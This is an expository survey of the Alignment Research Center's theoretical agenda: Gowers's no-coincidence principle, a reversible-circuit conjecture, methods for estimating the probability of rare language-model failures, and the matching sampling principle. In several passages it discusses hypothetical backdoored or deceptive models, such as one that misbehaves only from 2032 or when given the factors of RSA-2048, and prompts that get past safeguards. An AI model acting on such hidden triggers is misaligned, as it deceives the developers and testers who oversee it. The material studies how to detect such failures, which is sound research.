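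Gowers applies the principle only to events with a simple description. The six digits of π starting at the 20th decimal place are 626433, which is unremarkable, although any particular six digits had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing there. The equally unlikely digits 000000 would have been surprising. Even a simple pattern can be luck if it is not too unlikely. Six 9s in a row appear within the first 800 digits of π, which Gowers considers surprising, but not enough to need an explanation.

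ARC's favourite example is Chebyshev's bias. Every prime except 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. The two kinds are equally common in the long run, yet a count of the primes up to a given number nearly always finds more with remainder 3. Up to 100, 13 primes have remainder 3 and 11 have remainder 1, and remainder 1 first takes the lead at 26,861. In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated that remainder 3 leads 99.59% of the time, on a scale that gives each doubling of the range equal weight. The reason, roughly, is that the two kinds balance only if the count includes powers of primes as well. The square of any odd prime leaves remainder 1, so squares make up part of the remainder 1 count and fewer of the numbers in it are primes.

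Rubinstein and Sarnak had to make two assumptions about the zeros of Dirichlet L-functions (see the overview *Rubinstein and Sarnak*). These functions encode how primes are distributed among remainders. The first assumption, the generalised Riemann hypothesis, places all the important zeros on one line. Levent Alpöge announced a proof of it on 20 November 2026, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that four machine checks had finished without errors. The second assumption, linear independence, rules out whole-number relations between the heights of the zeros, and the figure of 99.59% still depends on it. Hayani (2025), in *Chebyshev's bias without linear independence*, had already derived a weighted form of the bias from the generalised Riemann hypothesis alone, so that form is now a theorem.

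### ARC's conjecture

Gowers's principle is too vague to prove or refute. ARC formulated a precise version in 2023 and published it in 2025 in Eric Neyman's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. This version concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate turns different inputs into different outputs, so the whole circuit only shuffles the possible strings of bits.

Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives C and an advice string π and meets two conditions:

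- For every C with property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

If n = 10, the circuit has 30 bits, and 2²⁰ inputs, about a million, end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffled at random, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. About 1,024 of them should therefore do so. The chance that none do is

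(1 − 1/1,024)^1,048,576 ≈ e⁻¹⁰²⁴,

or about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. For general n, it is about e^(−2ⁿ).

Some circuits do have property P. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an ending of n zeros into an ending of n ones. ARC conjectures that every circuit with property P has some structure that explains it, though usually a less obvious one, and that π can describe that structure.

The bet would fail if enough circuits had property P by luck. ARC's suggested recipe for a random circuit has n² layers of n gates, and each gate is one of the 40,320 reversible functions of three bits. For n = 10, the recipe can produce more than 10^6,000 circuits, so plenty of them should have P by luck. For n = 20, it can produce fewer than 10^70,000 circuits, and each has only about a 1 in 10^455,000 chance of having P, so none should have it by luck. Lucky circuits should appear again only when the number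 of gates gets close to 2ⁿ. V can check circuits that large without advice, because trying every relevant input takes time polynomial in the size of the circuit.

### What the 99% clause changes

If V had to reject every circuit without property P, instead of 99% of random ones, π would be a short certificate of P, and NP would equal coNP. Any circuit D that reads n bits and outputs one bit can be turned into a reversible circuit on three n-bit blocks, x, y and z. The new circuit never changes x or y. It leaves z unchanged if D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. When z starts as all zeros, the output therefore ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has property P exactly when D never outputs 1. A short certificate of P would then certify that D never outputs 1, and deciding whether a circuit never outputs 1 is coNP-complete.

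ARC's researchers, like most complexity theorists, think that NP and coNP differ. They expect the 99% version to be true anyway, because most but not all random objects look random. In a very long string of random bits, for example, the share of zeros is almost certainly between 49.9% and 50.1%, but this isn't guaranteed. V can therefore accept a circuit as soon as the advice shows a departure from randomness that might produce property P, without establishing that the circuit has P.

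Neyman gives the example of a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ settings of the scrambled bits end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. On average one setting does, and the chance that none do is 1/e, or about 37%. V must accept the 37% of these circuits that have property P, but may be unable to tell them from the rest. It can accept every circuit of this kind, because hardly any random circuit leaves a third of its bits alone.

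The figure of 99% is a convenient choice. Neyman suspects that V could reject all but an exponentially small share of random circuits. De Bona (2025), in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proved that the conjecture implies a version with any error rate ε above zero, given one extra assumption. His method gives the verifier a second look at its own mistakes:

1. Call C a false positive if it lacks property P but some advice makes V accept it. This has a short certificate, consisting of that advice and an input that violates P.
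2. Because "C lacks property P" is among the hardest questions in NP, an efficient translation can turn C into a circuit f(C) that lacks property P exactly when C is a false positive.
3. The new verifier accepts C only if V accepts both C and f(C), each with its own advice.

A circuit C with property P is not a false positive, so f(C) also has property P and C still passes. f turns a false positive into a circuit without property P, which V may reject. De Bona assumes that there is always some translation that makes V reject at least a fixed share of the remaining false positives. If that share is 10%, then 22 rounds reduce the error rate from 1% to just under 0.1%. But each round can make the verifier slower, and its running time may grow exponentially with 1/ε.

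De Bona mentioned that stronger assumptions might make the running time grow only in proportion to the logarithm of 1/ε. Neyman replied that there are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so an exponentially small ε would mean no mistakes at all, and the verifier would still run in polynomial time. ARC's conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, and he doubted that anyone could show this so easily. Hilton found the slower version plausible and said that it would not much reduce his confidence in the principle.

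### How ARC arrived at the statement

ARC first studied this question for triangles rather than circuits, according to one of its researchers in the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*. If there are three groups of 10,000 points, and each pair of points from different groups is connected with probability 1%, the result should contain about a million triangles, give or take a few thousand. By ARC's definition, a count well above ten million would be an outrageous coincidence. ARC proved that a short piece of advice is always enough to show the reason for such an excess to a verifier that runs in time proportional to the number of connections. The time limit matters because a slower verifier could count the triangles itself. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to other polygons and to permanents. ARC concluded that these problems were too simple to be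 interesting.

The first version for circuits covered those that read n bits and always output 1. It had two flaws. Deep random circuits often give the same output on every input, so always outputting 1 is no coincidence. A verifier could also run the circuit on a few inputs and accept if every output was 1, without advice. ARC then tried circuits that read 2n bits, write n bits and never output all zeros. This fixed the second flaw. With n = 100, a random function would output all zeros about once in 10³⁰ tries, so testing a billion inputs would not help a verifier. Reversible circuits fixed the first flaw, because long random ones appear to behave like random shuffles.

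A cleverer use of sampling might make the conjecture trivially true, and ARC says it would then revise the statement. One reader noticed that the conjecture is also trivial if every gate is a Toffoli gate, which flips one bit when two others are both 1. Such a circuit always maps the all-zeros input to itself, so it never has property P, and V can reject everything. ARC's recipe avoids this by allowing every reversible three-bit gate. ARC thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for an unsatisfying reason, so a proof might be less informative than a refutation.

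### Can something be true for no reason?

In *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons*, DeDeo (2024) uses complexity theory to challenge Gowers's principle. He proposes a weak version, in which every outrageous coincidence has a reasonably efficient proof. But if NP and coNP differ, a great many logical truths have only extremely long proofs, and adding new axioms doesn't remove the problem. Suppose some thousand-digit even number is not the sum of two primes, which would refute Goldbach's conjecture. Someone could in principle prove this by going through every smaller prime, but nobody would consider the list a good reason.

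DeDeo sees two main resolutions. A truth may have a good reason but no efficient proof, or the principle may be only a useful rule of thumb. If it is a rule of thumb, it might even seem more reliable than it is, because mathematicians who trust it would avoid the truths that violate it.

ARC takes the first option. Its verifier only has to distinguish circuits that might have property P from random ones, which it does without checking proofs. In addition, DeDeo's result is about statements that are hard to prove, and these can be true without being surprising coincidences.

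A commenter on ARC's post made a similar objection, using Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. He argued that most facts about simple programs have no shorter explanation than running the program. If a program stops after exactly 100 steps, for example, there may be no further explanation. Hilton answered that ARC does not expect a reason for facts like this. Ten bits can specify any of 1,024 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by chance. ARC expects a reason only when a coincidence is far too unlikely for the number of candidates to account for it. The count for n = 20 shows that property P meets this standard.

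The commenter was not persuaded. He replied that any system of heuristic arguments will have limits like those Gödel found for proofs, so some true statements will look like coincidences within it. The looseness of ARC's conjecture helps with the obvious counterexamples. For example, a circuit might flip its last n bits unless the rest of the input encodes a proof of a contradiction in some very strong system of axioms. There may be no short proof that no such input exists. V could still accept the circuit, because its structure, a test followed by a flip, could produce property P and appears in almost no random circuits. Nobody has ruled out other circuits whose structure is too well hidden for any verifier of this kind to detect.

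### From circuits to networks

In a preface to the post, Neyman wrote that ARC's belief in the conjecture is "at least partly load-bearing" for its belief in the whole agenda. A trained network has a far lower loss than a random one, which is a very surprising property, and ARC infers that something in the network's structure must explain it. If the conjecture proved false, ARC might lose confidence in this inference and change direction. If it is true, a working V would be a step towards the missing formal theory of heuristic arguments.

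But the conjecture does not logically imply anything about trained networks. One reader urged ARC to close this gap and suggested a version for transformers, in which short advice must exist whenever a transformer predicts some source of text with low average loss. ARC's objection to its own first attempt seems to apply here too, because a verifier could measure the average loss on sample texts and ignore the advice.

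In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) asked when a random network behaves like a random function. For very wide networks with random weights, they calculated how the correlation between the network's values on two inputs changes from layer to layer. By their formula, two unrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.32 after one ReLU layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. The correlation approaches 1 as layers are added, so a deep network responds almost identically to different inputs.

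Subtracting 1/√(2π), about 0.4, from ReLU reverses the trend. A correlation of 0.5 then falls to 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two, and eventually vanishes. Using an approximation for large widths, Dunbar and Aaronson proved that this happens exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over the standard bell curve. The S-shaped function tanh meets both conditions, unlike ordinary ReLU.

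They then stated a no-coincidence conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. Its version of property P is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an output that is negative in every position. As worded, this property doesn't look rare enough. Each input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving such an output, so on average one input does, and if the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks will have none. No verifier could accept all of those networks and still reject 99% of random networks. Checking only half of the output positions would raise the expected number of such inputs to 2^(n/2) and make the property rare.

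Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. They also point out that reversible circuits have one advantage over networks, because the dependence between a random circuit's outputs is exponentially small. For networks, they prove only that the dependence is polynomially small, and reducing it further might require exponentially wide networks.

Proving such a conjecture for random networks would still leave a larger gap, because the 99% clause limits V's mistakes only on random networks. Developers want to know about trained networks, which are highly structured. V could accept a trained network that lacks the desired property because the network's structure might produce that property. Developers would need an estimate of how likely the network is to have the property, which is closer to what the matching sampling principle requires. The conjecture also guarantees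 only that a suitable π exists, not that anyone can find it.

### Could anyone settle it?

Neyman, who has discussed the conjecture with several professors of theoretical computer science, reports that many theorists think it is false. De Bona is inclined to agree, but he points out that a refutation would be very hard. If NP equalled coNP, a perfect verifier would exist and the conjecture would be true. A refutation would therefore also prove that NP and coNP differ, and hence that P and NP differ.

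Constructing an infinite family of circuits and proving that they all have property P would not refute the conjecture, because that proof could serve as the advice for every circuit in the family. ARC replied that an indirect refutation would still be possible, in which a proof shows that every verifier must miss some circuit but doesn't identify which one.

ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can be neither proved nor disproved from ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, because it may be impossible to rule out that some circuit has property P by chance alone. Its researchers think they could still find a particular verifier that very probably works.

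There is little direct evidence for the conjecture so far. ARC generated small random circuits with property P and found the reason immediately obvious in each one. For large circuits, it relies mostly on the e^(−2ⁿ) estimate and on the intuition it shares with Gowers. By the time Neyman published the conjecture, ARC had not worked on it directly for some time. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have announced a proof or a refutation.

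## How can the chance of an event too rare to sample be estimated?

ARC's circuit conjecture is about outputs that never occur. Developers could often accept a deployed model that hardly ever fails, but they would need to tell a failure rate of one in 100,000 from one in a trillion, and sampling is very bad at this. If a failure has probability p, the chance of seeing none in N random runs is (1 − p)ᴺ. With 10,000 runs, this is about 90% for the first rate and almost exactly 100% for the second, so seeing no failures is little evidence for one rate over the other. As a rule of thumb, N runs without a failure rule out only probabilities above about 3/N. ARC calls estimating smaller probabilities "low probability estimation".

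Such small probabilities matter partly because people use models so much. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that rate, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day. Small probabilities also matter because inputs change after training. A prompt that random testing would produce once in a billion tries can become common once someone discovers that it gets past a model's safeguards and posts it online.

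In Eric Neyman's example for the Alignment Research Center, a catastrophe requires three independent one-in-a-million conditions, so its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing the catastrophe once by direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating each condition's probability separately and multiplying the results takes only about three million. The estimate is rough because each condition would occur only about once in its million runs. With ten million runs per condition, each would occur about ten times, and the product would typically be within a factor of two of the true probability.

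Fewer runs are enough only if the conditions are known to be independent. If they tended to occur together, the true probability could be 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate, and a few million runs would almost certainly not reveal the error.

### A benchmark for rare outputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested four estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. These models read a string of tokens (words or parts of words) and give every possible next token a score, called a logit. The event standing in for a catastrophe was that a chosen token, such as "tree", got the highest logit. The inputs were eight kinds of random text, including English words, Spanish and Python code, with each token drawn independently of the others.

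Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind through each model to find the true probabilities. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method had a budget of about 65,000 runs, too few for most of the targets to appear even once in plain sampling.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change. If an input is 10,000 times as likely under the new distribution, each success with it counts as 1/10,000 of a success. The methods differ in how they choose the new distribution:

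- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts each position in the text separately. It uses gradients to estimate how much each token there raises the target's logit on average, and makes the helpful tokens more likely.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high logit. It can therefore find combinations, for instance if the target wins only when the last two tokens match.

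The other two methods use what Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, which doesn't require finding an input that produces the target. The simpler one, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest one and fits a bell curve to the shortfalls. The curve then gives a probability that the shortfall is zero. In the talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), Hilton explained that ARC had found that bell curves describe the bulk of the logits well but not the extremes.

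### Quadratic logit decomposition

The more ambitious extrapolation method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), applies the presumption of independence to the model's last hidden layer:

1. Run n random inputs and record the 512 activations from which the model calculates its logits.
2. Change coordinates so that the activations are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. Statisticians call this whitening.
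3. Find the point closest to the average at which the target token would win. Call the direction from the average to this point d.
4. Split each recorded activation vector into a part a along d and a part b containing everything else.
5. Treat a and b as independent, and combine every a with every b. This gives n² synthetic activation vectors.
6. Return the share of these for which the target wins.

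In a much simplified case, suppose the target wins when a + b is above 10, and three runs give the pairs (6, 1), (1, 5) and (2, 2). The target never wins in these runs. But combining each a with each b gives nine pairs, and one of them, (6, 5), adds up to 11, so the estimate is 1/9.

With 65,536 runs, there are about 4.3 billion combinations. For any given b, the values of a that make the target win form a single interval, so the method doesn't have to check each combination individually. After sorting the a's, a computer can quickly count how many fall in each interval.

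The gain depends on how evenly the two parts contribute. For an event with probability 10⁻⁹, Wu and Hilton's formulas imply that QLD needs roughly 32,000 runs if a and b matter equally, 100,000 if b matters twice as much, and a billion, no better than sampling, if only one of them matters. Since a has one dimension and b has 511, the method needs a direction that matters far more than most.

### Which method did best?

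Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The loss is 0 for a perfect estimate, about 1.4 for one ten times too high, and about 6.7 for one ten times too low. The table gives average losses over the eight kinds of text. The first row gives the loss for the best single guess for all the tokens, which stands in for plain sampling because sampling could hardly tell such rare tokens apart.

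| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best on all three models, and MHIS was clearly ahead on the largest. QLD came next, but its advantage over a constant guess shrank in the deeper models. On the four-layer model, it did much better than the constant for English words (1.57 against 2.70) but only slightly better for hexadecimal strings (2.43 against 2.48).

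More runs improved QLD only up to a point, and it remained less accurate than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton concluded that the independence assumption was the cause. Whitening removes correlation, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, a number drawn from the standard bell curve is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square. However, QLD uses the same runs for all 256 targets, while the importance sampling methods need new runs for each one.

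The ranking also depends on how the estimates are scored. Many estimates were zero, which would make the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. In practice nobody would have those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reused the benchmark with a loss that stays finite at zero. They found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and that QLD tended to overestimate their probabilities.

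They also introduced a method that breaks a rare event into a series of likelier ones. It starts with a population of activation vectors, keeps those that come closest to producing the target, copies them, and moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that takes a copy back below the stage's cutoff. If a tenth of the vectors survive each stage and the survivors produce the target after seven stages, the estimate is 10⁻⁷. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat all of Wu and Hilton's on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer one. QLD did better than the new method under the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalises overestimates less than underestimates. An auditor worried about catastrophe might also prefer QLD's bias towards overestimates.

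The new method still samples, drawing from an assumed distribution of activations that can be wrong for extreme values. But it shows that sampling activations can work better than searching for inputs on ARC's own benchmark.

### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Most of the later work by other groups fixes the prompt and estimates how often a model's randomly sampled answers are harmful. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, always choosing the most likely next token. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

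Angell and colleagues then made harmful answers more common by adding a vector to the model's activations, and used importance sampling to correct for the change. This was as accurate as plain sampling with 10 to 20 times as many samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers. They also found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to how often harmful answers will occur in deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a set of test prompts to much larger numbers of prompts, but this works only if future prompts resemble the tested ones.

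Importance sampling can also go wrong without any obvious sign. If the altered model often produces one kind of harmful answer but almost never produces another kind that the original model gives, the estimate will usually be too low, however many harmful answers turn up in the sample. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and looks for altered models that make every kind of failure more likely by a similar factor.

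Liu and colleagues avoid the altered model. They generate many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals to copy the partial answers that look most likely to turn harmful and to drop some of the others. The model's internal activations guide the choice of what to copy. Each answer has a weight, and copies share the weight of their group, so if misleading activations lead to poor choices, the estimate is noisier but still right on average.

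### Why ARC still wants to use the weights

These sampling methods have to produce examples of the failure. Hilton's talk describes a model that checks the year whenever it receives an input, behaves well before 2032, and does something completely different once it is 2032. Testers could change the dates on some newspaper articles, but an intelligent model might notice that other details don't fit. Running the same prompt many times wouldn't help if the prompt doesn't convince the model that the year is 2032.

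Low probability estimation would make the testers' job easier, because they would need only a distribution that contains a convincing input somewhere. For example, they don't know who will be president in 2032, so they could fill in the name and other details at random. Suppose the estimator finds three neurons that each detect one detail, and determines from the weights that the model would misbehave if all three fired. It could then multiply their probabilities, as in Neyman's example, even if no one had found an input that activates all three. Developers could train the model to lower this estimate. Training against an importance sampling estimate, by contrast, amounts to ordinary adversarial training on the failures the search has found.

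SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 scrambled bits, is a cleaner example. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular output chosen in advance, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that output as zero. Treating the function as random immediately gives an estimate of about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

QLD is far from what Hilton wants because it uses only the last hidden layer. He also acknowledged that the distinction between methods that use a model's internals and methods that don't is somewhat arbitrary, since both importance sampling methods use gradients.

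### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's replies

David Matolcsi's post *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) starts with the question of which inputs the probability refers to. Suppose an analysis shows that a model fails on prompts that are extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. The chance of a prompt having all three would be 8 in a trillion if the properties were independent, but 2 in 10,000, or 25 million times higher, if they always occurred together. How strongly they are correlated depends on what people write, so the model's weights may not contain that information.

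ARC's answer was that an estimator needs only as much information about the world as the model has. Matolcsi finds this reasonable, but he points out that a model probably has no information about how often it will be provoked into some odd misbehaviour, so ARC's estimates wouldn't be much use for predicting that. He also spent a year at ARC and couldn't work out what "as much as the model knows" meant. Christiano gave it a more definite meaning in his 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. A model learns facts about the world in training only through their effect on its loss, so ARC would learn whatever facts are needed to predict the loss, and expects these to include everything the model could have learned.

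Mike Winer's overview for the Alignment Research Center gives a simple example of combining learned facts with calculation. If the inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown mean, one can estimate the mean from samples and calculate a network's average output from the resulting curve. This is more accurate than averaging the network's outputs on the same samples. For a rare event, though, the estimate would depend on the curve's shape far from most of the samples, and a wrong assumption about the extremes could make it very inaccurate.

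The estimate could instead be used only as a training signal, as in Neyman's adversarial training scheme, where it might help even if it was inaccurate. Matolcsi thinks this is promising, and that even much simpler tools than ARC's might be worth testing. But he doubts that the attacker could design a realistic distribution around a failure nobody can give an example of, and he worries that training would exploit errors in the estimate.

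Some triggers are also practically impossible to include. In an example that Matolcsi credits to Christiano, a model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but testers can't produce them because nobody can yet factor the number. A random guess of the right length has less than a 1 in 10³⁰⁰ chance of being one of the factors, so even a perfect estimator would give a negligible probability of catastrophe, and the training signal would be too small to distinguish from noise.

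An ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi named this among the objections that worried him most. Hilton's talk suggests a partial answer, which is to define a distribution by a condition its inputs meet, such as "inputs whose hash begins with many zeros", even if testers can't generate any such inputs. They could presumably do the same for "inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048". But they would first have to think of that trigger, and the model could have chosen any of countless others. Matolcsi reports that ARC expected to need a more sophisticated version of low probability estimation, or to rely on mechanistic anomaly detection, which doesn't have this problem.

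His biggest worry is that the estimates may be impossible to make. He imagines giving ChatGPT ten random dictionary words and trying to estimate the chance that it writes a reply of at least 100 words that ends in "I want to kill you". There are so many unlikely routes to that ending that he can't see how anyone could add them up. If the model can also search the web, the answer depends on what it finds there. One might settle for the probability that a scheming model assigns to its trigger appearing, but getting that number out of the model is the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

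Making the question purely mathematical doesn't help much. Developers could do this by defining the inputs as the output of a second neural network fed with random numbers. But the second network would have learned from real data, and Matolcsi replied that ARC would then have to explain that network. The ARC researcher agreed that any realistic use would involve real data, and said it seemed worthwhile to work on that problem alongside the purely mathematical one.

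In answer to *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, Matolcsi called Wu and Hilton's experiment a negative but inconclusive result for ARC's agenda, which seems fair. Parulekar and Liu's result makes activation-based methods look better, but it doesn't rely on the kind of explanation ARC wants. ARC responded to Wu and Hilton's experiment by returning to simpler networks with random weights, where its 2026 methods can beat sampling on some tail probabilities.

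## Can reasoning from structure always do as well as sampling?

ARC's work on random networks is part of a broader project that Eric Neyman described in a 2025 ARC post. The project's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle (MSP), is that whenever random sampling can estimate an average, a method that reasons from the structure of the computation can estimate it at least as well in the same time, given a suitable explanation.

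The precise version starts from an architecture M, such as MLPs of a certain size. M has parameters θ, takes a context c and a random input x, and returns a number M(θ, c, x). For a chess program, c could be a starting position and x the random choices made during the game. In the catastrophe-detector scheme, M would include both the model and the detector, so it would return 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise.

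ARC conjectures that every architecture has an estimator G that works for all θ. For each θ there must be an explanation π, no longer than a constant times the length of θ, such that G meets three conditions for every tolerance ε above zero:

- Time: G(θ, π, c, ε) takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² forward passes, meaning runs of M.
- Accuracy: averaged over random contexts, its squared error is no greater than that of sampling. In symbols, E_c[ (G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(θ, c, x)])² ] ≤ ε² E_c[ Var_x[M(θ, c, x)] ].
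- Method: G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves. With 1/ε² runs, its expected squared error is ε² times the variance of a single output. If ε is 0.01, sampling takes 10,000 runs, and its typical error is 0.005 when M returns 0 and 1 equally often.

ARC limits the length of π because it wants to learn π alongside θ, so a training step on π should take about as long as a training step on the network. Neyman also thinks a short π should be enough, because it would itself be an outrageous coincidence for an object to have far more separate pieces of structure than it has room to store.

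### Why the estimator needs a context

Neyman's first version of the principle had no context, so each θ had only one average to estimate. π could contain that average, and G could copy it without using the network's structure. With a context, G has to estimate an average for each value of c using the same π. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ of these averages, far too many for π to list.

G has to be accurate only on average over contexts. It can't be accurate for every context, because c might encode a program that M then runs on x. G would then have to estimate the average output of any program without advice about it, since the advice π can't depend on c.

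An estimate can be accurate on average over contexts and still be terribly wrong in one context out of a trillion, because that error would hardly affect the average. Christiano's 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* addresses this by giving G extra information, called advice. For a very specific question that takes n bits to describe, G may need another n bits on top of π. If the question is about one particular prompt, that is very little compared with a trillion-parameter explanation, but someone would still have to find those bits.

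For a network with random weights, all the weights can go into c, leaving θ and π empty. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* explains that such a network has no structure that anyone needs to point out. The next section covers the cases in which ARC has established versions of the principle, most of which are of this kind.

### What does "mechanistic" mean?

Without the third condition, the principle would be trivial, because G could just sample. Mike Winer's overview for the Alignment Research Center gives ARC's usual definition of a mechanistic estimator, which is one that never assumes unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This applies to every part of a network as well as to the whole. If two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, for example, a mechanistic estimator can't assume that they are correlated in general.

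Suppose a crude heuristic argument suggests that a function of n bits has an average of 0, but the function returns 1 on each of the 100 inputs an estimator tries. A sampling estimator would return about 1. According to Neyman, a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because the 100 observed values are no reason to change the estimate of 0 for the other inputs. For n = 100, that is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹. If the function always returns 1, this estimate is far too low, but ARC believes that a short explanation would then exist, and G could return 1 once π contained that explanation.

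Winer's example uses the Liouville function λ(i), which is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Suppose someone calculates λ for 1,000 of them and gets +1 for 520 and −1 for 480, which adds up to 40. The two kinds of estimator use this total differently:

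- Sampling divides by the 1,000 values checked: 40/1,000 = 0.04.
- The mechanistic estimator divides by all the numbers in the range: 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

The mechanistic estimator starts with an estimate of 0 because it assumes that λ is +1 about half the time and that its values at different numbers are uncorrelated. Each value it checks therefore corrects only one term of the sum. If λ behaves like a series of coin flips, the true average is typically within about 0.00003 of zero, so the mechanistic estimate is about 1,000 times as accurate as the sampling estimate, whose typical error is about 0.03.

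Mathematicians proved long ago that λ averages zero in the long run. Winer wrote that the second assumption was unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. That hypothesis is a special case of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, whose proof by Alpöge and Claude passed the machine checks that Rubinstein reported in November 2026. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the sum of λ up to N grows no faster than N^(1/2 + δ) for any δ above zero, which is roughly how a sum of coin flips would grow. This supports starting from an estimate of 0, but it doesn't make the values independent, so the hypothesis settles slightly less than Winer suggests. The values can't be independent, because doubling a number adds one prime factor, so λ(2i) is always −λ(i). Chowla's conjecture, that neighbouring values are uncorrelated in the long run, is a separate question.

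The relation between λ(i) and λ(2i) is the kind of fact that π could include. An estimator that had calculated λ(i) could then use it to get λ(2i), λ(4i) and so on without computing them separately. Winer acknowledges that his estimator could do very badly if the independence assumption is wrong, but ARC claims that there would then be a heuristic argument that could correct it.

A mechanistic estimator can still use randomness. Winer's estimator could choose its 1,000 numbers at random, as long as it didn't assume that the other numbers were similar. Neyman's rough test of whether an algorithm is mechanistic is whether it avoids random sampling, but he says this test isn't entirely correct.

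Winer also associates being mechanistic with breaking a worrying object into pieces that can't combine to produce the behaviour we fear. A single neuron can't be deceptively aligned, but analysing a model one neuron at a time would miss deception that arises from how neurons interact. The pieces therefore have to be simple, and a clever gambler with limited computing time must be unable to detect correlations between them. Many of ARC's algorithms add up terms of this kind. Winer suspects that this requirement is much weaker than the usual definition of "mechanistic".

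### The circuit that averages 0.49

Neyman argues for the principle using a circuit with 100 input bits. Mean propagation, which treats the inputs to each gate as independent, estimates that the circuit outputs 1 half the time. The true figure is 49%. For a random function of 100 bits, the figure would typically be within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ of one half, so the difference can't be luck. Sampling could detect it with about 10,000 runs. By the no-coincidence principle, something in the circuit must explain the difference, and Neyman considers two possibilities.

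Different gates might share inputs, which makes their outputs correlated. π can specify which inputs are shared, and G can then correct its estimate without running the circuit.

Alternatively, the output might depend on only the first ten bits. There are 1,024 ways to set those bits, and the circuit might happen to return 1 for 502 of them. Ten fewer than half is an ordinary result for 1,024 coin flips, so the gap needs no further explanation. π needs to contain only the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter. G can then run the circuit once for each of the 1,024 settings and get the exact answer, in about a tenth of the time it takes to detect the gap by sampling.

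If G has less time than that, it can check as many settings as possible and count the rest as half 1s and half 0s. With 100 runs, its typical error is about 0.015, compared with 0.05 for sampling. With 512 runs, its typical error is about 0.011, compared with 0.022 for sampling, which is the closest sampling gets in this example.

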